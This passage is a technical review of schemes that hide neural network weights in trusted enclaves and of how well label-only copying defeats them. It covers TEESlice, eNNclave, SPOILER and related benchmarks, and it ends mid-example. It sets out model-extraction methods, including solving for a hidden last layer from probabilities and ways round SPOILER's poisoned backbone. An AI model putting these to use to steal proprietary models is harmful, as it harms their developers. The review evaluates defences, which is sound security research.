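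The researchers also tested a language model, BART, on three tasks with two possible answers each. The surrogates' accuracy was 50.92%, 68.87% and 48.38% when the whole model was shielded, compared with 92.55%, 85.05% and 66.79% when it was unshielded. With the whole model shielded, the surrogates were about as accurate as random guessing on the first and third tasks.

The small query budget is an important cause of these low results, but they are low even for a few hundred queries. The best whole-model result on CIFAR-10 was 24.81%. That is less than half the fidelity of Jagielski and colleagues' surrogate, which was trained on 250 queried pictures, even though this copier started from a pre-trained public model. The copier may have used far fewer than the permitted 500 queries.

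The training settings may also have been unsuitable, because they came from Knockoff Nets, an attack that normally uses tens of thousands of queries. Poor settings would probably harm a public model that still has to learn the task more than a partial copy that already contains most of what the task requires. In that case, the benchmark exaggerates the difference between the two.

The paper's main comparison is sensitive to its baseline, the surrogate obtained under whole-model shielding. On average, the surrogate of a DarkneTZ network was 3.92 times as accurate as this baseline surrogate. The ratio was 6.0 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 for AlexNet on UTKFace, although the AlexNet surrogate had higher fidelity (95.64% compared with 91.62%). AlexNet's ratio was lower only because UTKFace has four classes, which made the baseline accuracy higher.

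In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, the researchers varied the query budget from 50 to 30,000. They plotted how accuracy changed under whole-model shielding but discussed only its comparison with TEESlice, finding no significant difference (p = 0.81). At 30,000 queries, the copier has labels for three-fifths as many pictures as the developer trained on, which makes this a very different test of whole-model shielding from the one in the main results.

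Other experiments give some idea of how much extra queries help. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used 50,000 queries for their label-only surrogates. Compared with those, the DarkneTZ surrogate of ResNet-18 would lead by about 17 to 21 points instead of 69 on CIFAR-10, and by about 41 to 51 points instead of 60 on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, the DarkneTZ surrogate of ResNet-18 needed fewer than 500 queries to reach about the same accuracy as Shi and colleagues' label-only surrogate reached with 200,000. The protected networks and query images differed, but on these figures, exposing the earlier layers reduced the queries needed by at least 99.7%. A good copy is still possible when the whole model is shielded, but it takes many more queries, which mainly add computing time on a device without a query counter.

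The share of computation that must be shielded would also change with the number of labels the copier can get. When the copier has very few labels, almost any exposed layer is valuable, so the enclave has to hold nearly everything to protect the network as well as whole-model shielding does. With plenty of labels, the copier gets a good surrogate even when everything is hidden. Whole-model shielding then protects less, and a smaller shielded block might match it. The 82% figure therefore applies to one small label budget, and a lower figure at a larger budget wouldn't mean the network was safer.

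### What probabilities would add

The networks in the benchmark returned only labels in every test, so the gap between 88.97% and 20.16% measures how much the exposed weights help a copier who sees only labels. It doesn't show how much more faithful the surrogates would have been if the networks had returned probabilities.

When only the last layer is hidden, the difference could be large. Let *a* be the 512 values that ResNet-18 passes to its last layer, all of which the copier can read. The last layer computes a logit for each class *k* from its weights *w*ₖ and bias *b*ₖ:

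zₖ = wₖ · a + bₖ

Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities cancels the softmax's common denominator:

log(pₖ / pⱼ) = (wₖ − wⱼ) · a + (bₖ − bⱼ)

For each pair of classes, this is a linear equation with 513 unknowns: 512 differences between weights and one between biases. In principle, 513 sufficiently varied inputs determine them all. The copier could then add the recovered last layer to the exposed layers to get a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same probabilities as the original on every input. This would take only slightly more queries than the benchmark allowed. In practice, rounding would introduce errors, especially when the network is so confident that the smaller probabilities are close to zero.

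A label provides much less. If the enclave returns class *c*, the copier learns only that its logit is at least as high as every other:

(w_c − wₖ) · a + (b_c − bₖ) ≥ 0 for every class k

Many last layers satisfy a few hundred such conditions, and they can disagree on other pictures. Hiding the scores could therefore explain why the copy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a measured fidelity of 89% instead of being essentially exact. The calculation works because a single layer is linear before the softmax. With several shielded layers, the copier can't solve for the weights as directly, even with full probabilities.

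This affects how far the benchmark's results apply to DarkneTZ itself. If the normalised outputs that DarkneTZ returns are full probabilities, a developer who uses it unchanged gives the copier the equations as well as the label, and the benchmark's fidelity figures are too low.

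## A public feature extractor with a private classifier in the enclave

The copies in the 2024 benchmark were so faithful mainly because developers had trained the exposed layers on private data. A developer can avoid this by choosing the split before training, so that the layers outside the enclave keep the weights of a public backbone and training on the private data changes only the weights inside. The device's owner then learns nothing new by reading the exposed layers. Both eNNclave and TEESlice work this way, but they put the private weights in different places.

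### eNNclave: a frozen backbone with private last layers

The indoor-scene network that Schlögl and Böhme built to test eNNclave has a frozen VGG-16 backbone with 14 million weights. A pooling layer averages the backbone's 25,088 output values down to 512 before they enter the enclave. Three private layers inside the enclave, with about 5 million weights, turn those 512 values into scores for 67 kinds of scene.

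The drawback is that the backbone's features can't adapt to the new task. To measure the effect on accuracy, Schlögl and Böhme trained each network twice on the same data, once with every layer trainable and once with the backbone frozen. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Backbone's original training data | All layers trained | Backbone frozen | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
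| Indoor scenes (67 classes) | ImageNet | 59.7 | 57.1 | 2.6 |
| Indoor scenes (67 classes) | Places, a collection of scene photographs | 62.9 | 60.1 | 2.8 |
| Star ratings of CD reviews (5 classes) | Book reviews | 48.5 | 47.0 | 1.5 |

The choice of backbone mattered about as much as freezing it. The network with a frozen Places backbone was slightly more accurate than the ImageNet version with every layer trained. The text result is weak evidence because the test set had only 200 reviews, so a difference of 1.5 points is three reviews.

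Zhang and colleagues report a far larger loss. They put the last layer of each benchmark network in the enclave, replaced the other layers with a public backbone, and found that accuracy fell by 34% on average. They give no table for this figure and don't say whether it is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy.

The 34% figure may also be a misprint. Zhang and colleagues describe it as about ten times TEESlice's loss, which they put at 0.34%, but 34% would be a hundred times as much. A loss of 3.4% would fit that description and be close to Schlögl and Böhme's results, which amount to losses of between 3% and 4.5% of the original accuracy. But a loss that small would be an odd reason to leave eNNclave out of the benchmark. The loss could also really be 34%, because this version apparently had one private layer instead of three, and the tiny CIFAR pictures look quite different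 from the photographs that public backbones are usually trained on. I wouldn't treat 34% as the loss to expect in general from freezing a backbone.

Neither paper reports an attempt to copy an eNNclave network. Schlögl and Böhme count an attack as successful if it learns the secret weights faster than it could by repeatedly querying a fully hidden network. They argue from the design that the exposed layers can't help with this, and they leave attacks on partly known models to future work.

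### TEESlice: private layers throughout the backbone

TEESlice gives the developer more to train by placing small private layers, called slices, alongside the backbone from beginning to end. The private data can therefore influence the features as well as the final decision. Zhang and colleagues always use a ResNet-18 as the backbone, even when replacing a network of another design.

Each slice transforms the output of one backbone layer and feeds the result into a later layer. It is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer that feeds the same later layer. Training starts with slices between all pairs of nearby layers. An importance score multiplies each slice's output, and training adjusts the scores along with the slices' weights. The developer first removes the slices with scores below 0.05, then repeatedly removes the least important of the rest and retrains, as long as accuracy stays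 within 1% of the original network's.

The average loss of 0.34% excludes AlexNet, which TEESlice improved because a ResNet-18 is a stronger network. The fairest comparison is with an original that was also a ResNet-18, where TEESlice lost 1.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.2 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on STL10, and gained 1.3 on UTKFace. All three losses exceed the procedure's intended limit of 1% and are about as large as those Schlögl and Böhme measured for eNNclave.

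When the network runs, the GPU computes the backbone's linear operations and the enclave does everything else. The slices mix private information into the values passing through the backbone, so the enclave has to hide those values from the GPU, a problem eNNclave doesn't have. In their longer paper on TEESlice, Li and colleagues explain that an owner who could see the inputs and outputs of a shielded linear layer could work out its weights by solving linear equations. With several shielded layers, the owner could train a replacement on the same input-output pairs.

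TEESlice hides each value *h* by adding a random number *r* and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. The GPU applies its linear operation *g* to the masked value, and the enclave then subtracts *g*(*r*), which it has in advance:

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h) (mod p)

Suppose that *g* multiplies by 3, *p* is 101, *h* is 5 and *r* is 99. The sum of *h* and *r* is 104, which is 3 modulo 101, so the GPU receives 3 and returns 9. The enclave subtracts 3 × 99 = 297 and gets −288, which is 15 modulo 101, the correct value of 3 × 5. The GPU receives only the number 3, which any value of *h* could have produced with a different *r*.

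The enclave can use each mask only once, and Li and colleagues point out that preparing *g*(*r*) takes about as much computation as running the linear layer. Either the enclave prepares it in advance or the developer does so and sends the results to the device. Several reviewers of the conference paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues reply that the device could request another batch when it runs low.

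If the developer supplies the masks, it could also use them to limit copying. Every answer uses up masks, so the developer would know roughly how many answers each device had produced and could refuse to send more masks. Zhang and colleagues don't propose this, but it would give an offline network something like an online service's query counter.

### How much work the enclave does

In the twelve tests, the slices averaged 4.95% of the computation, whereas protecting the last layers instead required hiding 82% to prevent copying. The slices' share ranged from 0.34% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on both CIFAR datasets. Zhang and colleagues seem to have measured the share against the original network instead of the ResNet-18 that replaces it, which would explain why the largest networks have the smallest shares. For ResNet-18 itself, the share was between 3.8% and 5.3%.

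TEESlice slows inference more than these shares suggest. On a desktop computer with SGX, its versions of ResNet-18 processed between 47 and 65 images a second, compared with 7.7 for whole-model shielding and 289 for the unshielded network. They were therefore 4.4 to 6.2 times as slow as the unshielded network, whereas the earlier formula, which assumes that an enclave is 30 times as slow as a GPU, predicts a factor of at most 2.5. Across TEESlice as a whole, moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36% of the time, and the backbone's non-linear operations, which also run in the enclave, took another 21%. Preparing the masks apparently takes additional time.

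Zhang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 18 times over shielding the whole model, but much of that comes from replacing VGG-16 with a smaller network. When the original was a ResNet-18, the speed-up was between six and nine times, still enough to exceed the 30 images a second they consider necessary for real-time use.

### How faithful the copies were

Zhang and colleagues attacked TEESlice the same way they attacked the other schemes. The copier knew the backbone and the layout of the slices, but not the slices' weights. The table shows fidelity in per cent, averaged over the benchmark's five networks.

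| Dataset | TEESlice | Whole-model shielding | Only the last layer hidden (DarkneTZ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.7 | 16.5 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 71.8 |
| STL10 | 31.4 | 19.5 | 94.1 |
| UTKFace | 49.5 | 46.3 | 94.9 |
| All four | 29.6 | 23.9 | 87.6 |

TEESlice is much closer to whole-model shielding than to DarkneTZ. Adversarial transfer was also low, averaging 12.0%, compared with 15.4% for whole-model shielding.

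Zhang and colleagues call the protection equal to whole-model shielding, which slightly overstates it. The TEESlice copies were more faithful than the copies of fully shielded models in 15 of the 20 tests, and for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fidelity was 31.11% compared with 14.93%. Another table in the preprint gives higher TEESlice figures for three of the STL10 tests, which would raise the STL10 average to 35.2%. A likely reason for the difference is that the comparison involves different networks. The TEESlice surrogates all started from a ResNet-18 and mainly had to learn some small slices, while the others started from a public version of the original design and had to learn everything that private training had changed. Leaked weights can't explain the difference, because the exposed weights were public.

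Zhang and colleagues also tried two other surrogates against TEESlice, the plain backbone without slices and a model with the original network's design. Average fidelity was 31.2% for the plain backbone, 30.5% for the surrogate with slices (using the higher STL10 figures) and 29.4% for the original design. Knowing where the slices were didn't help overall, and on CIFAR-100 the plain backbone did better than the surrogate with slices, at 17.7% compared with 10.8%. A copier who tried all three and kept the best would average about 34%, though a copier facing whole-model shielding could presumably also gain by trying several designs.

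All these figures depend on a very small query budget, whereas the CIFAR-100 experiment used up to 30,000 queries. In that experiment, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed no significant difference in the surrogates' accuracy (*p* = 0.81). The test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether one side tends to score higher. Zhang and colleagues describe the fidelity results as similar, and report that surrogates built on the plain backbone performed only 0.76% better, in relative terms, against TEESlice.

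The 0.76% is more informative than the *p*-value, because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none. A test like this can also miss an advantage that appears at some query budgets and reverses at others. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset on which TEESlice copies had been less faithful than the whole-model copies, so it was the least likely to expose a weakness in TEESlice. Even if the two designs are equally hard to copy at every budget, both might be easy to copy at 30,000 queries.

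The text results add little. With BART, surrogates of the TEESlice versions reached 50.92%, 68.64% and 46.93% accuracy on the three tasks, all within 1.5 points of the results under whole-model shielding. The first figure matches the whole-model result to two decimal places, which suggests that both surrogates assigned every sentence the same label. If so, neither learned the task, and the comparison doesn't show which network was harder to copy. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy for the text tasks, not fidelity.

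### What outputs reveal about one linear layer

The simplest version of eNNclave has a single linear layer in the enclave. If that layer turns 512 features into scores for ten classes, like the last layer of the benchmark's ResNet-18, it has 5,130 parameters. The copier can run the public backbone, and therefore knows the features of every input. How much the copier can learn about the layer depends on what the enclave returns.

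**Logits.** With a single feature, each logit would be a straight line, *z* = *wa* + *b*, and two points would fix it. With 512 features, the copier needs 513 inputs. Their feature vectors have to be affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. For example, a vector halfway between two others always has logits halfway between theirs, so querying it would reveal nothing new. The copier adds a 1 to the end of each vector, to account for the bias, and puts the vectors side by side as the columns of a square matrix *A*. With the logits as the columns of a second matrix *Z*, the whole layer is:

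[W b] = Z A⁻¹

The 513 answers contain 5,130 logits, exactly as many numbers as the layer has parameters.

**Probabilities.** Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a developer could add the same 512 weights and the same bias to all ten classes without affecting the output. The copier can't recover these 513 numbers from any number of inputs, which leaves 5,130 − 513 = 4,617 that the probabilities can determine. If the probabilities are precise, 513 inputs are still enough to find them, and the missing numbers don't matter in practice because they never affect an answer.

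The copier also can't recover the overall scale of the logits from labels, which leaves 4,616 numbers to recover. With unlimited labels, it could in principle reproduce the label for every input but still wouldn't know how confident the original network was. It may learn even less if a class never gets the highest score, because the labels then put only loose limits on that class's weights.

Losing the scale is a minor matter. The larger loss is how little each label reveals about the other 4,616 numbers. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If the copier wants each number to 8 bits, which means picking one of 256 possible values, the total is:

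4,616 × 8 / 3.32 ≈ 11,100 labels

That is about 22 times as many inputs as the copier would need with precise logits or probabilities.

The bound comes from counting label sequences. There are at most 10ⁿ sequences of *n* labels, so *n* labels can distinguish at most 10ⁿ layers, however the copier chooses the inputs. The choice of 8 bits is arbitrary, and 4 bits would halve the number of labels.

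The real requirement for 8 bits is almost certainly higher, because a label carries 3.32 bits only if the copier considers all ten classes equally likely. If the surrogate already predicts the right label 90% of the time, and the other nine classes are equally likely when it is wrong, the next label carries only 0.79 bits on average. At 99%, it carries 0.11 bits. As the surrogate improves, labels for ordinary pictures provide less information, and most of the remaining information comes from pictures close to a boundary between classes.

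### High agreement with far fewer labels

The bound applies to recovering the weights, which a copier may not need. Suppose the backbone places pictures of each class in a tight group, well apart from the others. Ten labels, one for each group, might then be enough for a surrogate to agree with the network on nearly every picture. Those labels carry only 33 bits, so the layer's exact weights would remain almost entirely unknown. The surrogate might still disagree on pictures between the groups, but ordinary test pictures would rarely fall there.

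The benchmark's result for DarkneTZ shows that something like this happens in practice. On CIFAR-10, the copier had fewer than 500 labels from a ResNet-18 whose last layer is exactly this size. Those labels carry at most 1,660 bits, or about a third of a bit for each of the 4,616 numbers, yet the surrogate reached 88.97% fidelity.

With eNNclave, the copier would probably need more labels than this. DarkneTZ's exposed layers were already trained to separate the ten classes, while a public backbone is trained on other data and may mix some classes together. With frozen backbones, accuracy on indoor scenes was only 57% to 60%, so many of those pictures probably lie close to a boundary, where a small error in the surrogate's weights can change the label. A better backbone would improve the developer's accuracy but would also make the copier's task easier.

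### A smaller problem for the copier

Suppose a developer freezes a public ResNet-18 backbone, trains a new last layer and puts only that layer in the enclave. Moving the backbone into the enclave too would hardly improve the protection if the copier could identify the backbone and download it. It would mainly stop the copier from feeding the last layer feature values that no photograph would produce. Apart from this, Schlögl and Böhme are right that exposing the backbone reveals nothing.

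The developer could instead have trained all 11 million weights on private data and put the whole network in the enclave. The copier would then have to learn how the features had changed as well as how the last layer used them. Freezing the backbone leaves only 5,130 numbers unknown, so the network is easier to copy even though no private weight has leaked. Matching whole-model shielding of the frozen network is therefore a weaker achievement than matching whole-model shielding of the fully trained one.

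TEESlice falls between the two. It has few private weights compared with the backbone, but they affect features throughout the network, and the masks stop the copier from seeing those features. The calculation for a single linear layer therefore doesn't apply to it.

A single linear layer on fixed features is also easier to train. Its cross-entropy loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The poor solutions that kept Stanton and colleagues' deep students from matching their teachers therefore can't arise in the same way. The copier's remaining difficulty is a lack of informative labels. The eNNclave network for indoor scenes has three private layers, so its loss isn't convex and some of the optimisation problem returns.

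Freezing the backbone may also make adversarial attacks easier. DarkneTZ surrogates probably had high transfer rates because they shared layers with the original model. An eNNclave surrogate can share just as many, because those layers are public. TEESlice's low transfer rate doesn't rule this out, since its slices change the shared features and its surrogates had barely learned their tasks.

A direct test of the argument would keep the public backbone fixed, train a new last layer on the enclave's labels and measure fidelity at several query budgets. It would also need a control in which the copier used true labels and made no queries, because the developer's and copier's classifiers start from identical features and might agree on many pictures even without queries.

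Neither Schlögl and Böhme nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test. The closest is the attack on TEESlice with the plain backbone, where the copier had the right public network and a few hundred labels. The attack's fidelity averaged 31.2%, but the copier lacked the network's actual features because the private slices had changed them, so this result doesn't contradict the idea that known features make copying easy. The training settings may also have been poor, as in the rest of the benchmark.

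The split-learning experiments suggest the opposite. With the early layers fixed and five layers hidden, Train-ME reached 71.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from only 50 labelled images. But those early layers had been trained on the private data, so a copier with a purely public backbone would probably need more labels.

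## Defences of 2025 and 2026 tested against label-only copying

After the 2024 benchmark, designers could match the protection of whole-model shielding by putting most of the network in the enclave or, like TEESlice, by keeping private weights out of the exposed part. Four newer schemes are meant to give the same protection but run faster. TensorShield hides selected weights anywhere in the network, Amulet scrambles all of them, and Phantom and SPOILER make the exposed part misleading. All four return only a label. Three of the papers include a surrogate test, but the test conditions differ too much for a simple ranking.

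### Choosing which weights to hide

The most revealing weights need not be in the last layers, as Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, argue. They give each tensor (here, the block of weights belonging to one layer) a score:

score = [(1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ] × [1 − cos(f_private, f_public)]

The first bracket measures how much the tensor's *n* weights contributed, on average, to reducing the training loss. The second compares two heat maps showing which parts of a picture matter to the network's decision, one from the protected network and one from the public model it started as. If the maps are identical, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0, because a copier can get the same behaviour from the public model. The developer would shield a tensor with an importance of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.2, which scores 0.24, before one with an importance of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.95, which scores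 0.04.

The developer then simulates the attack, hiding tensors from the top of the ranking down until the surrogate is at most one percentage point more accurate than under whole-model shielding. To save time, the developer judges each attempt by how quickly the surrogate's loss falls in the first 20 or so passes through the data, instead of training for 100. The chosen tensors run in the enclave or, if that is faster, outside it in disguised form.

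For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough, but hiding the last four layers, which held more than 85% of the weights, was not. The 8% isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 82% for last layers, because theirs is a share of computation, and early layers do a lot of computation with few weights. On a phone-class board, an answer took 0.124 seconds, compared with 0.299 seconds when the enclave ran everything.

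Across four networks and four datasets, the surrogates were on average 1.03 times as accurate as those under whole-model shielding. This is partly because the developer keeps hiding tensors until a simulated copier does about that badly, and Sun and colleagues used the same attack, Knockoff Nets, for both the simulation and the test. The result shows that the selection works against that copier. A copier with more labels or better training settings might get more out of the privately trained weights that remain exposed.

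### Weights masked so they can leave the enclave

Amulet puts every layer on the GPU, but only after the enclave has multiplied the weights by secret random matrices:

W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢ Qᵢ

Suppose the weight is 3, the input is 5 and the two masks are 2 and 4, using single numbers in place of matrices. The GPU receives a masked input of 5 × 2 = 10 and a masked weight of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. It returns 60, which is the correct answer, 15, multiplied by the second mask. The next layer's masked weight includes a division by 4, so the masks cancel from layer to layer and the enclave only has to unmask the final result. The enclave also adds fresh random values to each input, so the owner can't work out the masks by submitting specially chosen pictures.

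ReLU operations need a different mask, because mixing values together would change which of them are negative. Before each ReLU, Amulet switches to a mask that shuffles the values and multiplies them by positive random numbers. Multiplying a value by a positive number before a ReLU multiplies the result by the same number, so the output is still masked in the same way and the GPU can switch back afterwards.

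Mao and colleagues argue that the masked weights carry no information about the originals, because any weight matrix could have produced the same masked matrix with different masks. This claim is slightly too strong. Multiplying by invertible matrices never changes a matrix's rank (the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others), so the masked matrix reveals the rank of the original. This leak is small because trained layers usually have full rank.

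The Amulet paper doesn't report training a surrogate. If the masking works as intended, the copier learns nothing useful except the labels, and a surrogate should do as well as it would against whole-model shielding at any query budget. Amulet would then share that baseline's weaknesses. Shi and colleagues' label-only surrogates, for example, would do just as well against an Amulet version of the same network. The network's owner gains speed, since Amulet answered eight to nine times as fast as an enclave running the whole network, though it took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected network.

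### Surrogates that did no better than guessing

*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) adds small extra layers to a trained network. The original weights stay fixed while the new layers are trained to make the network's answers as wrong as possible. The enclave holds a key that records which layers are extra, and uses it to keep the correct results and discard the others. Anyone who runs the exposed network without the key gets answers about as accurate as guessing.

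The extra layers slow the network down. With layers added throughout a ResNet-18, a batch of 100 pictures took 37.1 milliseconds on a recent SGX processor with a GPU, compared with 34.3 milliseconds when the whole network ran in the enclave. Adding them only at the three most effective positions cut the time to 11.3 milliseconds, compared with 17.4 for TEESlice.

In the copying test, the surrogates started from a public pre-trained model and trained on the answers to 30,000 CIFAR-100 pictures. For all three network designs, their accuracy was 10% on both ten-class tasks and 1% on CIFAR-100, which is what a model would score by always naming the same class.

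A copier with correct labels would probably have done much better. When the protected network's task was CIFAR-100, the query pictures came from that dataset, so correct labels would have made them ordinary training data. In a separate experiment by Bai and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with random starting weights reached 37.3% on CIFAR-100 from a tenth of the training set. The copier probably queried the network without the key and received false labels, though the paper doesn't say so. If it did, the test doesn't measure label-only distillation by a phone's owner, who is normally an authorised user and sees the correct label every time the app runs.

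In the other experiment, the copier had the exposed network and 10% of the private training data. Surrogates built on the exposed network averaged between 8.5% and 12.1% accuracy. Those with random starting weights averaged 51.3%, and those that started from the public backbone used for the TEESlice comparison reached up to 79.3%. Phantom therefore makes the exposed weights a worse starting point than random ones, but a copier who notices this can discard them and start from a public model.

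The comparison with TEESlice also appears to contain a mistake. Bai and colleagues list the exposed part of TEESlice's ResNet-18 as 95.47% accurate on CIFAR-10, but in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark that is the accuracy of the fully trained private network, which TEESlice replaces and never exposes.

### How SPOILER poisons the exposed backbone

*SPOILER* (Kang, Choe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the enclave runs a small side network next to a backbone on the GPU. The side network reads intermediate values from the backbone but sends none back, so the two can run at the same time. An automated search chooses the side network's design by testing candidates for accuracy and speed on the device, within a limit on enclave memory.

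The developer then trains both parts together with this loss:

L = β · CE(combined, y) + (1 − β) · KD(combined, teacher) − λ · CE(backbone, y)

CE is cross-entropy against the true label *y*. The first term trains the combined network to give the right answer. The second distils a teacher network into the combined one. The third is the self-poisoning term. It has a minus sign, so the total loss falls when the backbone alone gives wrong answers.

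If the backbone alone gives a picture of a cat a 50% probability of being "cat", its cross-entropy is 0.69. At 1%, the cross-entropy is 4.61. With λ = 0.01, the value used for VGG-16, the third term goes from −0.007 to −0.046, so training steadily pushes the backbone, by a small amount, towards worse predictions of its own. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, this term could eventually dominate the others, so Kang and colleagues cap the size of the gradients. A larger λ makes the backbone's own predictions worse but can also make the combined network less accurate.

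The poison goes into the copier's starting weights, not into the answers. The enclave still returns the combined network's labels, which have to be accurate for the app to work. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 95.84% of these labels were correct, slightly more than for an ordinary fully trained network. To spoil distillation from labels directly, a developer would have to return some wrong ones, and honest users would get them too. If the enclave returned probabilities instead, the developer could distort those of the losing classes without changing the winner.

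Kang and colleagues tested SPOILER only on hard labels. The copier queried the network with a number of pictures equal to 1% of the network's training set, or 500 for CIFAR. It trained a surrogate that started as a public model overwritten with the exposed weights. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy in per cent. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

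| Network and task | Last three layers or blocks hidden | TEESlice | Whole model hidden | SPOILER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.07 | 67.76 | 67.37 | 14.21 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 62.54 | 21.74 | 21.99 | 3.12 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 37.06 | 25.14 | 25.52 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.93 | 57.92 | 57.56 | 12.36 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 40.70 | 21.01 | 21.33 | 2.20 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 27.78 | 15.51 | 14.42 | 1.55 |
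| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.56 | 93.98 | 93.27 | 10.00 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 76.60 | 32.11 | 32.03 | 1.41 |
| ViT, Tiny-ImageNet | 79.08 | 45.23 | 43.65 | 0.53 |

SPOILER's figures for copy accuracy are far below those for whole-model shielding, but no split can protect a network better than hiding all of it, because a copier can always ignore the exposed part, download a public model and train it on the labels. Against a SPOILER network, this should give roughly the accuracy in the "whole model hidden" column, which for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is about 58%, rather than SPOILER's 12%. The copier could find the better starting point by training a surrogate from each and checking which agrees more often with the enclave on a few spare pictures.

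A copier might do better still by keeping the exposed layers and training only a replacement for the hidden ones, as copiers did in the split-learning experiments. The side network gets all its information from intermediate values that the owner can read, and those values are good enough for a small network to reach 95.84% accuracy. The main text of *SPOILER* reports no attack of this kind. Such an attack could fail, because the side network can draw on several layers of the backbone and 500 labels are few, but there is no obvious reason why the poisoning would prevent it.

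The rest of the table helps in judging older designs. In all nine tests, the copier was between 4 and 45 points more accurate when the last three layers were hidden than when the whole model was shielded. With TEESlice, its accuracy was always within two points of its accuracy under whole-model shielding. These results support Zhang and colleagues' claim about TEESlice using surrogates that had learned something, which surrogates in their own benchmark rarely had.

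The whole-model surrogates were also much better than in 2024. Kang and colleagues report only accuracy, but with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the protected network scored 95.44% and the surrogate 57.56%, so the surrogate's fidelity was at least 53%. Zhang and colleagues measured a fidelity of 20.16% for the same network and task, with nearly the same query limit. This is further evidence that Zhang and colleagues' baseline surrogates were unusually poor.

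### What each test covered

The four schemes' tests compare as follows.

| Scheme | What the copier could see | Query budget | Starting model | Surrogate's accuracy, beside whole-model shielding | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorShield | Labels and the unshielded weights | At most 1% of the training set's size | Public model with the exposed weights copied in | 1.03 times as high on average | Fidelity, probabilities, larger budgets |
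| Phantom | Labels, possibly false ones | 30,000 | Public model | 10% on ten-class tasks and 1% on CIFAR-100, with no whole-model result | Fidelity, probabilities, the whole-model baseline, whether the labels were correct |
| Amulet | Labels, masked weights and masked activations | Unlimited in the proof | None | Not tested | Any surrogate experiment |
| SPOILER | Labels and the poisoned backbone | 1% of the training set's size | Public model with the poisoned weights copied in | 12.36% beside 57.56% (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Fidelity, probabilities, larger budgets, a replacement side network |

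Absolute accuracies aren't comparable between rows, even for the same architecture. Sun and colleagues' protected ResNet-18 scored 86.71% on CIFAR-10, almost nine points lower than the one in Kang and colleagues' tests.

### Is label-only access a good enough goal?

TensorShield and Amulet both aim to leave the copier with nothing more useful than labels. Mao and colleagues exclude copying from outputs because it requires only that the model work normally, and Sun and colleagues also don't try to stop labels from leaking information. This scope is reasonable because moving weights in or out of an enclave can't change what a correct label reveals, and comparing a split model with a fully shielded one isolates the damage done by the split. A developer can address label leakage separately, for example by having the enclave count queries.

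A defence that matches whole-model shielding may still give very little protection. With 500 labels and the whole model hidden, the copier's ViT reached 93.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five points below the protected network's 98.63%, so the two must have agreed on at least 91.9% of the test pictures. The copier started from a public model that already recognised everyday objects and needed only a few labels to learn these ten classes. On CIFAR-100, 500 labels gave only 32.03%, so matching whole-model shielding would give much more protection there.

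The baseline, whole-model shielding, also protects less as queries accumulate. Sun and colleagues call the 1% limit a practical assumption that earlier work shares, but nothing enforces it on a device without a query counter. Shi and colleagues' label-only surrogates for CIFAR-10 gained about six points of accuracy when the budget grew from 5,000 queries to 200,000. A defence that matched whole-model shielding at every budget would have allowed the same improvement.

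A match at one label budget does not guarantee a match at another. Amulet's match should hold at every budget if the masks are secure, because the argument for it doesn't depend on how many labels the copier has. TensorShield's match was measured with few labels, and most of its privately trained weights can remain visible, so it needs to be tested at several budgets. With 500 labels, the copier may be unable to replace the hidden tensors well enough for the visible ones to help, but with 5,000 the visible ones could become useful. The match could also persist at 5,000, because a copier with that many labels does well even without the visible tensors.

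Accuracy is also too narrow a measure for some copiers. A surrogate that shares most of its weights with the original may repeat more of its mistakes than an equally accurate surrogate built from labels alone. The 2024 benchmark showed that even a poor copy can help craft adversarial pictures when it shares the original's layers. TensorShield's selection stops when the surrogate's accuracy is low enough, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure how well adversarial pictures transfer from the surrogate to the original. A network that passes their test might therefore still help a spammer get past the filter.

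## Recovering exact weights from labels alone

Surrogates differ from the protected network partly because of how attackers train them, and the labels may contain enough information for a much closer copy. Cryptographers have studied this by treating a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher, which an attacker tries to work out by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Since 2024 they have shown that labels alone can determine the weights of some networks almost exactly, so a label-only interface doesn't limit fidelity in principle. However, the first demonstrations used very small networks or left out parts of the attack.

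### Bends in the boundary between labels

A ReLU neuron is active when its weighted inputs and bias add up to more than zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, every logit is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The boundary between two labels lies where their logits are equal, so it is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches on or off, because the linear formula for the logits changes there.

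Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and one hidden neuron that computes max(0, *x* − 1). The network answers "cat" when the following score is positive and "fox" otherwise:

score = y − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

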